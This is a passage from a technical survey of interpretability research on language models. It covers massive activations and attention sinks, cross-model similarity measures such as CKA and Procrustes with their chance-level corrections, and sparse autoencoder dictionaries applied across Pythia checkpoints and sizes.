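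In Qwen3.5, whether peak activation rises with model size depends on the choice of layer. The survey's table lists peaks of 122, 956 and 167 for the models with 0.8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, but the 167 comes from one representative layer. The maximum over the whole 27-billion-parameter model is about 1,850, and with that figure the peak rises with size.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, had peak activations 14 to 23 times lower than conventional models of similar total size. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512 and the conventional Qwen3-32B at 35,328. This comparison covers only two pairs of models, and their developers may also have trained them differently.

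The survey includes four training checkpoints of Ling-mini. The peak activation rose 34%, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024, 9,600, and then 10,240 after 20 trillion. Over the same period, the listed median at the peak token fell from 3.59 to 1.32. The peak-to-median ratio therefore grew by more than 250%, from about 2,100 to about 7,800, although the two medians may come from different layers.

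The survey is observational and does not identify a cause for any of these differences. Unrecorded differences in training could explain each one. Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests, is closer to a controlled experiment because the starting weights are the same. Tuning left the peak activation of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged and lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 30,848 to 22,144. In both models, the high values in the middle layers barely moved, even though tuning changes a model's behavior quite a lot.

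### What the large values do

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed that massive activations work like the fixed bias term $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. The group then changed four of these values at the layer where they first appear, while the model ran. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's predictions and cut its mean accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages changed almost nothing (68.95% against 68.94%). So the model needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

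An attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when none of those tokens is useful. Heads learn to put it on a token with little content, called an attention sink. In this account, which the survey traces to 2023 work by Bondarenko and colleagues, massive activations mark the sink so that heads can direct unneeded attention to it.

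Some experiments support this. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned slot that every head could attend to, and it developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model. Another option is a gate that lets a head scale down its own output. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, the layer-averaged peak in Pythia-410M never exceeded 69.4 with the gate, compared with 320 without it.

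Attention sinks are less closely tied to large values than this suggests, though. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a gate at a different point shrank the early spikes but left part of the attention sink in place, so models can apparently mark a sink in other ways.

In most of the Llama and Qwen models examined in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), one or two early blocks write the massive activations, the residual stream carries them along, and a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and MLP count separately, block 4 writes them and block 62 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer.

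For the affected coordinate $k$, the early MLP behaves approximately like

$$\text{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx g_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ a unit direction and $g_k$ a gain. Because of the square, small differences in alignment become large differences in size. At a width of 4,096, $\tilde h$ has length 64 (ignoring the learned scale). With a gain of 2, an input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.1 produces an output of 82, and one with a cosine of 0.8 produces about 5,200. The squared length of $\tilde h$ equals the width, so a model four times as wide would write a value four times as large at the same gain and alignment. This alone could make peaks grow with scale.

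A token's position mostly determines whether it triggers this amplifier. More than 98% of vocabulary items produced a massive activation when the group placed them first in the text, and they rarely did so elsewhere. The first token can only attend to itself, so early attention applies the same transformation to it in every text and pushes it towards $s$. Massive activations can also occur without the amplifier. Models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with a plain linear layer in place of the MLP, or with attention blocks only, still reached peaks of 688 and 637 respectively. In the 27-checkpoint survey, activations jump suddenly in the early layers of Qwen2.5 and stay high, but grow gradually with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

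These accounts are largely compatible, since an amplifier could write a constant that serves idle heads. None of them explains why later blocks leave such values alone. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which the Eye Fears* that this is because later blocks barely read the affected coordinates, though they continue to write to them. They measured this in the weights of four models. They also tracked one of these, with 1.28 billion parameters, across 21 checkpoints. The MLPs' weak reading of the coordinates that would become massive was clear by step 2,300, before the amplifier appeared at step 4,500. They acknowledge that this order doesn't show that one causes the other.

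Normalisation probably explains why zeroing these coordinates is so destructive even if later blocks hardly read them. Suppose a token at width 4,096 has one coordinate of 2,500 and ordinary coordinates of about 0.5. Its rms is about 39, so the ordinary coordinates reach the next block at about 0.013. Without the large coordinate, the rms is 0.5 and they arrive at about 1, nearly 80 times stronger. The large value would then matter mainly because it shrinks everything else at that token, which is consistent with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' finding that normalisation turns different spike tokens into nearly the same vector.

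Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make a network more robust by keeping its inputs away from the points where its units switch on or off, so small disturbances have less effect. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the top six activations cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random ones cut it only to 6.1%. But zeroing the top six also halved ordinary accuracy, from 41% to 21%, so it is hard to separate lost robustness from general damage. The group says it doesn't know what causes massive activations to emerge.

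### Experiments that change training

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how much attention collects on sink tokens.

| Training run | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 billion tokens | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
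| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Attention heads of size 16 instead of 128 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Normalising block outputs as well as inputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |

The best and worst models in the table have similar peaks, 1,848 and 1,447. Doubling the training data halved the peak, but in Ling-mini the peak rose with more training, so longer training has no consistent effect. The effect of head size fits the Pythia study, where models with fewer, larger heads had a higher long-run ratio. Developers often change the size and number of heads as they scale up a model, so these changes could produce an apparent effect of scale.

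*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* looks more closely at how the values develop, using the released Pythia checkpoints and a 51-million-parameter model that its team could retrain.

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. The dominant coordinate was 207 with one seed and 263 with another, and three Pythia-410M runs with different seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. In Pythia-410M's default run, the eventual top three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

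Weight decay then limits how large the values get. The team repeated its continuation experiment at several strengths of decay. Stronger decay brought the peak forward and made it lower, roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is now the decay coefficient. Without decay there was no peak within the window. The team explains the relation as a balance. The optimiser's push on the weights that write the coordinate falls as $c/m$, where $m$ is the activation's size, while the pull of decay grows as $\lambda m$. The two are equal at

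$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

so four times the decay halves the peak. The team chose the $1/m$ form to match the measured slope, so the slope doesn't confirm it, and the sweep had only four nonzero values of $\lambda$. But the direction agrees with the 7-billion-parameter run in the table, where removing weight decay more than tripled the peak.

The balance doesn't explain the later decline. At the standard decay, the norm of the writing weights kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The team doesn't know why it fell.

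In one experiment, a massive activation that had been removed started to grow back over 200 to 300 further training steps. When one was doubled, further training removed 73% of the excess. Spreading the same increase in rms over the 16 largest coordinates led to almost the same correction, 71%, so the correction seems to depend on the token's total size and not on the massive coordinate in particular.

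Finally, the large values become concentrated in a few coordinates. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared norm grew from 55% to 99%, mainly because the other coordinates shrank. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The three are redundant, so removing only one would underestimate the group's effect. It is still unknown what determines which coordinates stay large.

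### Large values and the comparison of features

Massive activations, the largest values in the network, are the clearest case against treating an activation's size as a measure of what the model represents. They are nearly the same for every text, their size depends on weight decay, and the coordinate where they appear depends on the random seed. Removing them breaks the model, but a doubling of the maximum activation between two checkpoints is not evidence that the model represents anything more strongly.

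The distortion that extreme activations cause in norm-based units also changes during training. Consider a feature at Pythia-410M's sink token that has no component along the top three coordinates. The remaining coordinates hold 45% of the squared norm at step 16,000 and 1% at step 143,000. Even if the feature keeps the same share of the squared norm in those remaining coordinates, its cosine with the full activation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.7, so the feature would appear to weaken to a researcher tracking the cosine.

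Dropping the first few tokens helps in models like LLaMA2-13B, where the large values appear only at the starting token. It may not be enough in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, where Fahradyan and colleagues found large values at every token. In those models a researcher also has to find the large coordinates, separately for each model and seed, and check whether the result holds without them. For this check, replacing the coordinates with their average over many texts is better than setting them to zero, because it keeps the token's norm roughly intact.

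## Aligning activations from models of different width

Sun, Chen and colleagues found the massive activations at coordinates 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and at coordinates 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. The smaller model is 4,096 coordinates wide, so it has no coordinate 4743. Matching coordinates by index wouldn't work even between models of equal width, because nothing in training ties coordinate 17 of one model to coordinate 17 of another.

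If we swap coordinates 17 and 300 in a trained model's embeddings, its normalisation gains and every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, its predictions stay exactly the same, but whatever was at coordinate 17 is now at 300. Training starts from random weights and does not favour one ordering, so two runs will generally end up with different ones. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that a rotation that mixes coordinates can also preserve the computation. Rotations are not completely interchangeable, though, because the learned gains and the optimiser treat each coordinate separately.

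Researchers compare activations from models of different width either by finding a map from one model's activation space to the other's, or by comparing only how the activations for different inputs relate to one another within each model.

### Mapping one space onto another

Run the same $n$ inputs through models A and B. Stack A's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and B's in a matrix $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings $Y$ as close as possible to $X$:

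$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F = VU^\top, \qquad \text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, a factorisation that can be computed directly. The formula works because the squared distance expands to $\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(X^\top YQ)$. Only the trace depends on $Q$, and $Q = VU^\top$ maximises it, which minimises the distance.

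Suppose four inputs have activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in A, and (0, 6), (0, −6), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in B. The models' first coordinates are uncorrelated. Procrustes swaps B's coordinates to give (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), exactly twice A's activations.

A rotation can't change the size of the activations, so the factor of two remains. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns the distance into a score, $1 - \lVert X - YQ^*\rVert_F/\lVert Y\rVert_F$. In the example, the score is 0.5 even though the two sets of activations have the same shape. Since a transformer's overall scale is arbitrary, a researcher should first divide each matrix by its own $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, which raises the score to 1.

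Restricting the map to rotations preserves lengths and angles, so a researcher can carry a feature direction from one model to the other and still compare projections. An unrestricted linear map could stretch some directions and shrink others, which could hide the difference in strength that the researcher wants to measure.

The formula also assumes equal widths. A common workaround is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, and researchers have used Procrustes alignment to compare Pythia models of different sizes. The fit minimises the total squared error, so it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. A faint feature can therefore be misaligned even if the overall fit is good.

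### Comparing relations among inputs

The alternative is to make a table for each model of how every input relates to every other input, then compare the two tables. This needs no map between the models, because with $n$ inputs both tables are $n \times n$, whatever the models' widths.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most widely used of these measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

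$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

This equals the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of inner products, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the numerator and denominator are both $36^2 + 4^2 = 1{,}312$, so the CKA is 1. Rotating B's activations leaves the CKA unchanged, and so does doubling them, because that multiplies both the numerator and denominator by four. CKA therefore doesn't depend on the activations' overall size, but it does depend on their relative sizes. If B's activations for the last two inputs were (6, 0) and (−6, 0), as large as those for the first two, the CKA would drop to 0.78.

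Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each model, often as one minus their cosine similarity. It then calculates the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. The result depends only on the order of the distances, so stretching the activations doesn't change it if that order stays the same.

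Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual kNN) keeps even less information. Each input's score is the fraction of its $k$ nearest other inputs that are the same in both models, and the final score is the average over all inputs. If an input's three nearest neighbours are *a*, *b* and *c* in one model and *b*, *c* and *d* in the other, it scores 2/3.

| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores | Score for unrelated activations |
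|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | Rotation; overall size only if normalised first | Rises with width |
| Linear CKA | Inner products of all pairs of inputs | Rotation and overall size | Rises with width |
| RSA | Order of all pairwise distances | Also any stretching that keeps the order | About 0 |
| Mutual kNN | Sets of nearest neighbours | Everything except who is near whom | $k/(n-1)$ |

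These measures deliberately discard the size of activations, so they cannot show that a larger model represents something more strongly. They are useful for the earlier question of whether two models organise the same inputs in the same way. Scores are comparable only within one version of a measure. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants of CKA gave different outputs on the same data.

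### Chance similarity grows with width

CKA compares two models' tables of inner products between inputs, and it often gives a high score to models with nothing in common, which ought to score zero. In a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and almost equal in length. Every model's table then looks the same, with large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small values elsewhere.

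The size of the effect is easy to derive in the simplest case, where $X$ and $Y$ are independent and have width $d$, with entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

1. After centring, each of the $d^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ has a mean square of $n-1$, so the numerator of CKA averages $(n-1)d^2$.
2. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ has a mean square of $(n-1)(n+1)$, and each of the $d(d-1)$ others has a mean square of $n-1$. Together they make $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$ average $(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)$.
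3. The same holds for $Y$, so the denominator is about $(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)$, and

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

The result is approximate because it is the ratio of two averages instead of the average of the ratio. With 5,000 inputs, the chance level is 512/5,512 = 0.09 at width 512 and 4,096/9,096 = 0.45 at width 4,096, so two unrelated wide models would look almost five times as similar as two unrelated narrow ones. For one model of each width, the chance level is the geometric mean of the two values, here 0.20.

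Gröger and colleagues describe the effect as growing with $d/n$, which is accurate when the width is much smaller than the number of inputs. At a width of 4,096 with 5,000 inputs, $d/n$ is 0.82, but the actual effect is 0.45.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of pairing the inputs at random:

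$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X \, \text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the activations effectively occupy. It is 10 for ten equal variances and close to 1 if one variance dwarfs the rest. For the random data above, it comes to $(n-1)d/(n+d)$, which gives $d/(n+d)$ again and so confirms the derivation. If the activations of two 4,096-wide models had participation ratios of 100, their chance level with 5,000 inputs would be 0.02. The confounder is therefore effective dimension, and width only matters as far as a model spreads its activations over it.

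The inflation also affects models that share a signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for two such models and a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true value is 0.25. In two families of real vision models, tested on 1,024 images, the size of the correction rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

At width 4,096, using 100,000 inputs instead of 5,000 lowers the chance level for the random data from 0.45 to 0.04. Researchers can also use a debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies such a correction, and Shi and colleagues prove that it gives an average of zero under random pairing. Mutual kNN is barely affected, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or 0.0098 for the usual choice of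 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

### The best of many layer pairs

It usually isn't clear which layer of a small model corresponds to which layer of a large one, so researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Some pairs score high by luck, and a longer list contains more lucky pairs. For $M$ pairs of unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

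where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ its spread and $C$ a constant. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 2,304 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. But larger models are usually both deeper and wider, which means that the search starts from a higher chance level and also takes the maximum over more pairs.

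### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data itself, by destroying the pairing between the two models' inputs and leaving everything else as it was:

1. Calculate the score to be reported, for example the highest CKA over all layer pairs. Call it $T$.
2. Shuffle the rows of model B's activations, so that A's activation for one text sits opposite B's activation for another. Use the same shuffle in every layer of B. Then recalculate the whole score, including the search for the best pair.
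3. Repeat step 2 with $K$ different shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Pool $T$ with the $K$ shuffled scores, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 200$, this is the 191st of 201.
5. Calculate the p-value as one plus the number of shuffled scores that reach $T$, divided by $K+1$.
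6. Report the calibrated score, $\max\big((T-\tau)/(1-\tau),\, 0\big)$.

Suppose a pair of wide models has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.46, while a pair of narrow models has a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10. The calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.22, so the narrow pair is more similar after calibration.

In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero at every width and depth that Gröger and colleagues tried. Correcting each layer pair separately was not enough, because taking the maximum over the pairs inflated the result again.

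The method assumes that inputs are interchangeable. This would be wrong for individual tokens in a language model, because tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the researcher should shuffle whole texts instead.

### The Platonic hypothesis after correction

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on one shared model of reality, even if one network is trained only on images and another only on text. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models scored as more similar to vision models.

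Gröger and colleagues repeated that comparison with 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its best similarity score. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, which they ran on a smaller set of models. For mutual kNN, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so images and text share some global structure. But calibration removed most of the evidence that this global similarity increases with capability.

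The proposed Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. A version of CKA sensitive only to exact distances between very close inputs showed no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that calibrated agreement weakens as the required match in distances gets stricter.

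The number of inputs determines how local the surviving agreement is. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, which may be as broad a group as "other pictures of birds". When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. They conclude that images and text share coarse categories, but not the fine structure within them.

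Two models of the same modality agree much more closely, and such pairs kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same test. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap between Pythia-410M models with different seeds hardly changed as they enlarged the set from 256 to 16,384 inputs. Same-modality pairs are the more relevant case for comparing language models of different sizes or at different checkpoints, and these results suggest that the neighbourhoods of such models are similar enough to compare.

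The evidence that global convergence disappears is also weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best observed score. If the best pair scores 0.40 and has a chance level of 0.05, but another pair in the same models has a chance level of 0.35, the threshold is about 0.35 and the calibrated score is 0.08. The calibrated score would have been 0.37 if the researcher had chosen the best pair in advance.

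They tested this on four families of language models. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, reduced it from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and left it nearly unchanged in Pythia (0.93 and 0.89). The calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families at a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend in either direction.

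Preprocessing may matter as much as calibration. The original protocol clips extreme values before comparing activations. Without that step, the trends halfway through the BLOOMZ models reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN. So even the neighbourhood result depends partly on how a researcher treats the largest activations.

### A few inputs with very large norms

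CKA is especially sensitive to large singular values because it sums their squares, whereas Procrustes sums the values themselves. In the example with four inputs, the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are 36 and 4, so the first direction counts 81 times as much as the second in CKA and 9 times as much in Procrustes. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes CKA's greater sensitivity to high-variance directions to this difference.

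This sensitivity explains a pattern in large image networks. A map of the CKA between every pair of layers often contains a bright block, a long run of layers with similar representations, which appears only in networks that are large for their training set. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a small group of images caused the block, so it does not by itself show that the layers are redundant. The activations for these images had much larger norms than the rest and pointed in a similar direction, so they made up most of the variance in every layer of the block. The images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same network.

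When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. They also followed a network through 300 passes over its training data. The similarity map barely changed after the 20th pass, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. Two checkpoints can therefore have nearly identical similarity maps even when different images dominate them.

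Nguyen and colleagues left language models, in which the dominant inputs are mostly particular tokens, to later work. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction in GPT-2 holds 97% of the variance over all tokens, but only 4% when the first token of each text is excluded. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token only reduced the share from 98% to 91%, while Gemma-2-2B had no dominant direction to begin with (9% in both cases). *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 when measurements were averaged over all tokens, but not when the first token was excluded.

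Outliers can also distort similarity measures based on rankings. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that one extreme outlier can become a "neighbour" of nearly every other input and push mutual kNN towards zero.

Shuffling single tokens wouldn't expose this problem. If two models both give the first token a huge activation, the true pairing scores close to 1 and shuffled pairings score close to 0, so the calibrated score stays high even though it reflects only the position of the first token. Shuffling whole texts while keeping every token at its position should work better, because first tokens would still be paired with first tokens and the chance level would rise. The simplest check is to recalculate the score without the dominant tokens or the dominant direction.

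Researchers still interpret such blocks as stages of processing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses them to locate an intermediate stage in five models. It applies CKA to the directions that represent tokens rather than to activations on a text, so a few high-norm inputs can't cause the pattern in the same way. It also checks the boundaries against four other diagnostics.

### Similar spaces and correct maps

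A high CKA score doesn't show that a particular map between two models is right, because CKA is computed without the map. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with linear maps between the activations of Pythia models. Applying a random rotation to a fitted map left the CKA unchanged, but $R^2$, the share of the variance that the map predicts, dropped to about −0.96. Predictions with the same variance as the target but no relation to it would give an $R^2$ of roughly −1, because their errors have about twice the target's variance.

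A map passed the first test if either CKA or $R^2$ exceeded 0.5 on new data, and 12 of 20 deliberately false maps passed. The second test perturbed model A's residual stream at one position, used the map to transfer the perturbation to model B, and compared the resulting changes in the two models' outputs. All 20 false maps failed this test, and the genuine map passed in each of the four Pythia set-ups.

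## One feature dictionary applied to many checkpoints and sizes

A map between two models relates their whole activation spaces, but a researcher may want to know whether both models have a particular feature. The method that takes the least compute is to train a sparse autoencoder on one model, freeze it, and run the activations of other checkpoints or sizes through it. Each feature number then refers to the same direction in every model, so researchers don't have to match features between dictionaries. The method assumes that a concept keeps its direction from one model to the next.

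### A dictionary from the last Pythia-12B checkpoint

Sawmya and colleagues used this method to follow the same concepts through training and across model sizes:

1. They took 26,074 exam questions in subjects such as physics, law and history, joined each one to its answer options, ran the text through Pythia-12B, and kept the activation at the last token.
2. They trained an autoencoder with 512 features on these activations from the final checkpoint. They set $k = 1$, so each text activates exactly one feature, the one with the largest score.
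3. For each feature, a language model read the ten texts with the strongest activations and wrote a short label. It then used the label to guess which of ten new texts activate the feature. The group kept the features whose F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, was above 0.9.
4. They assigned features to nine subjects by how close the label was in meaning to the subject's name.
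5. They ran the questions through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and through the nine smaller sizes, and recorded the share of labelled concepts that were active. For the smaller models, they first rotated the activations into the 12B model's space with Procrustes alignment.

They chose $k$ and the dictionary size by label quality at the final checkpoint, which doesn't test how well the dictionary transfers. Only 211 of its 512 features fired during training.

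In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of the concepts were active. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points by step 30,000, rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000, and ended above 99%. Across model sizes, almost all of the rise came in a single jump of 92.9 points between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Sawmya and colleagues read these jumps as the times and sizes at which concepts emerge. They suggested that the dip reflects either a reorganisation of the features or a temporary drop in training effectiveness.

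The method largely determines both ends of the training curve. The group labelled only features that were active on texts at the final checkpoint, so nearly all of them had to be active there. At step 0 the weights are random, and there is no reason to expect the activations to line up with directions the model will use 143,000 steps later. The curve could rise even if the model had learned every concept by step 1,000. The dip and the jumps are more informative, but they could have several causes other than the emergence of concepts.

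### Concepts that change direction

Suppose an early checkpoint represents physics along (1, 0) with strength 5, and the final one represents it along (0, 1) with the same strength. A feature trained on the final model reads the second coordinate, so it scores 0 early and 5 late. The concept seems to emerge during training, although the early checkpoint already represented it just as strongly.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They matched features between successive checkpoints by correlating their activations over 20,000 tokens, without using their directions, and followed about 50 features per model that stayed matched through most of training. By step 1,000, these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training,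 but their directions were still close to random relative to the final ones.

They also put the step-1,000 directions of 51 features into the final Pythia-160M. The prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features altogether (0.90). So a direction from one checkpoint can be useless in another, even for a feature that responds to the same text. Subject concepts like physics may behave differently, though. The group selected these 51 features for their stability, which favours firing patterns that settle early, and nearly all of the loss increase from removing them came from 19 features with little clear meaning, such as detectors of broken characters.

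Directions don't always change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, where the model ranks "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's output matrix to the same activation reverses that ranking. In this case, a direction from late in training picked up information that was already present at step 1,000.

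To tell whether a concept emerged during training or its representation only moved, a researcher could train a dictionary on an early checkpoint and apply it to later ones. If the early dictionary has a feature that is active on the same physics questions as the late dictionary's feature, the concept was already present. If most of the early features seem to vanish later in training, the share of active features mainly reflects the distance between checkpoints. A check that needs less compute would be to rotate the checkpoints into the final model's space, as Sawmya and colleagues did for the sizes, and see whether the concepts missing at step 30,000 reappear.

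### Activations that the dictionary doesn't fit

A dictionary can also fail on another model more generally, because it has only learned to describe activations like those of the model it came from. The standard check is the fraction of variance unexplained, the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

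It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always predicting the mean $\bar{x}$.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies this check to pruned models, which have some of their weights set to zero. A published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model, with 11.4 active features on average. After the smallest half of the weights were removed, the dictionary left 7.7% unexplained, with 4.5 active features. Part of this drop in active features may come from the dictionary rather than from a loss of concepts in the model, because the unexplained variance also grew sevenfold. A gentler method that removed just as many weights left 2.4% unexplained, with 11.0 active features.

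Autoencoders that count a feature as active only above a fixed threshold have another problem. If the threshold is 1 and all activations shrink by 15% between two checkpoints, a feature at 1.1 drops to 0.94 and disappears, although the mixture of features is unchanged. Top-k dictionaries avoid this because rescaling an activation vector doesn't change which scores are largest.

With $k = 1$, however, the number of active features can't reveal a poor fit, because exactly one feature fires even on an activation that the dictionary can't describe. Sawmya and colleagues don't report reconstruction error for the other checkpoints, which would be the most useful number to add. It would need to be compared with the error of a dictionary trained on each checkpoint, since some checkpoints may be harder for any dictionary to reconstruct.

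He and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the final version of Pythia-160M's output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token. The autoencoder explained 79% of that matrix's variance but failed on early versions. Autoencoders of the same size trained separately at 32 checkpoints explained 73% to 82% at every one. Sparse features therefore described the early matrices about as well as the final one, but the features learned from the final matrix did not carry over to them. This result is about weights, and the same test on activations could come out differently.

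Even a newly trained dictionary can suddenly have far fewer active features when the geometry of the activations changes. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. The activations had collapsed onto a few directions, and training the autoencoder ten times as long made almost no difference. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, about 580 features stayed active throughout.

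This collapse in the smaller model could explain part of the jump between 160 million and 410 million parameters if Sawmya and colleagues used last-layer activations, as their description suggests. It couldn't explain the low shares at 14 to 70 million parameters unless those models had a similar problem.

### One active feature per text

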